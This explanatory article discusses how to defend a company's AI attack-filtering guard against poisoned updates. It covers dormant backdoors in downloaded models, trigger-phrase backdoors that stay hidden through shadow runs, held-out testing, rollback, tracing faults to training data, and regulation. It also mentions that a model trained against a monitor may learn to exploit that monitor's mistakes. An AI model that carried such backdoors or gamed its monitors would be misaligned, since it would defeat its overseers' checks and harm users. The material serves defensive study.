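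A company that builds on a base model downloaded from the internet may also be starting with one that has been tampered with. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) study models that someone has altered before publication so that they behave safely at first but turn harmful after ordinary fine-tuning. In their experiments, up to 92.5% of attacks on the language models produced harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless data.

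The defence first records the downloaded model's responses to harmful requests and has the model write a harmless version of each request. During fine-tuning, the program previews each change to the parameters and penalises any that would make a safe response to a harmful request less likely, or the same response to the harmless version more likely. With this defence, at most 2% of attacks produced harmful answers, and the rate of harmful actions by AI agents fell from as much as 93.9% to at most 14.2%. The defence relies on the downloaded model behaving safely at the start.

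### Tests kept apart from the training data

A new guard needs tests from outside the flagged messages, since those leave out whatever the old guard missed. Training a model to pass a monitor's checks also makes passing them weaker evidence of good behaviour, because the model may have learned to exploit the monitor's mistakes.

Uber requires each new set of lists to pass tests on curated examples with clear answers, difficult attacks and samples of live traffic. Engineers keep the conversations that prompted a change separate from the ones used to test it. They also keep related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign together in one of those two groups.

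Keeping related messages together in either the training set or the test set prevents inflated scores. Suppose 40 of 100 test attacks are close copies of attacks in the training set. A guard that catches all 40 copies and half of the other 60 attacks scores 70%, although it catches only 50% of the attacks that are new to it.

Pal and colleagues tested three successive versions of the allowed lists on separate parts of a benchmark, so that no version was tested on examples used to develop it. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then 96.7%. The share of unacceptable messages wrongly approved fell from 11.5% to 5.1% and then 2.7%. However, the share of acceptable messages wrongly blocked fell from 4.8% to 2.7%, then rose to 3.9%.

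These results suggest that the guard learned something general from the edits. But each version was tested on a different part of the benchmark, so small changes may only mean that the examples were easier or harder. About 17% of the main benchmark's messages are repeats, and many of its attacks come from templates. Pal and colleagues do not say whether they kept these related messages together in this test, as Uber does in production.

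A company testing its method on old traffic should also train only on labels it would have had at the time. When Brad Miller and colleagues trained a malware detector on labels that only became available months later, it appeared to catch 91% of malicious files instead of 72%.

Stored tests cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of. For the model behind its chat characters, Meta also requires what Nie and colleagues call a red-teaming review, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. This can reveal new weaknesses, but it takes skilled people and has to be repeated for every version.

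### Trial runs and rollback

In shadow mode, a new guard classifies live messages while the old one still makes the decisions. Pinterest ran its model this way for three weeks before deploying it. Uber follows the shadow run with a limited release, in which the new version makes real decisions for part of the traffic. If the new version does worse, engineers stop the release and keep or restore the previous one.

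Suppose the toll company gets 100 genuine invoice disputes a day and a poisoned guard would block half of them. A one-day shadow run would reveal about 50 unexpected blocks. Staff would then read the messages, because a disagreement between the guards doesn't show which one is wrong.

A shadow run is much less likely to reveal a backdoor that works only with a secret phrase, because the attacker can wait to use the phrase until the new guard is in charge. A shadow run also cannot show how customers will respond to the new guard's decisions, since they never see them. A limited release can show this, but it exposes some customers to the new guard's mistakes.

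Rolling back an update leaves the guard unable to stop the attack that prompted it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but that rollback removed an unwanted personality without reopening a security hole. A guard's owner may need a temporary block on the new attack while engineers repair the update.

### Tracing a fault to its training data

After restoring the old version, engineers still have to find out which examples caused the problem. Reddy and colleagues calculate the direction in which each training example would push a model's parameters and compare it with the direction in which unsafe answers would push them. The examples that match most closely are the most likely causes. To save time, the researchers do this only for the last four blocks of the network. They processed all of their roughly 939,000 examples in about an hour on eight powerful graphics processors.

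One test of the method mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 similar examples of secure code. Training on the insecure code had made two models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Given a random example of each kind, the method would rank the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Chance would give 50%, so the ranking was useful for the Mistral model but weak for the Qwen model.

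Filtering the full collection this way also worked better than asking another model to pick out unsafe text. One type of attack succeeded 47.7% of the time on a Qwen model trained on all the data, 47.3% after the other model's filtering and 37% after Reddy and colleagues' filtering. But their method removed about 188,000 examples, and they do not claim that the patterns they noticed in those examples caused the harm.

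If the toll company's guard began blocking invoice disputes, staff could use the wrongly blocked messages to rank the latest training examples by how likely each was to have caused the fault. They would then have to retrain the guard without the highest-ranked examples and see whether the fault disappeared. Reddy and colleagues suggest this kind of investigation but have not tested it on a poisoned guard.

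Good records allow a simpler search. If one of eight daily batches caused the fault, engineers could identify it in three rounds of retraining by leaving out half of the remaining candidate batches each time. The search is harder when several batches contributed, or when random differences between training runs hide the effect.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. If such a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but it does not specify an audit rate or a voting method.

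These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 15. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

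A guard on a toll company's customer-service chatbot would probably not count as high-risk. The rule on continued learning also applies less clearly when a company trains a new version separately and then releases it than when the live system changes itself.

In the United States, NIST's guidance on attacks against machine learning is voluntary. Its suggested defences against poisoning include cleaning the training data and combining the votes of several models.

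### How much checking is worth the delay

Every check delays the update, which gives attackers more time. Suppose a new trick gets past the toll company's guard five times a day. During a three-week shadow run, another 105 attacks would get through. Suppose also that one update in 20 is bad and would block 50 honest customers a day for two days before staff noticed. Releasing updates immediately would then block an average of five honest customers per update. If the company considers a blocked customer about as bad as a successful attack, three weeks is far too long to wait.

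A one-day run would result in only five successful attacks and would probably reveal the 50 unexpected blocks. An increase in missed attacks is harder to detect, since even ten a day would be only about one in 1,000 unflagged messages. The company can use stored tests to check for known attacks within hours, so it should run them before release and continue its audits afterwards.

The company could also block the new trick immediately with a temporary, narrow rule, then retrain after staff have checked the training examples. Peng and colleagues' text-matching rules would suit this purpose, though they are weak against altered attacks. The company should check messages caught by the temporary rule as carefully as any other flagged messages before training on them, because an attacker may have written the message that inspired the rule.
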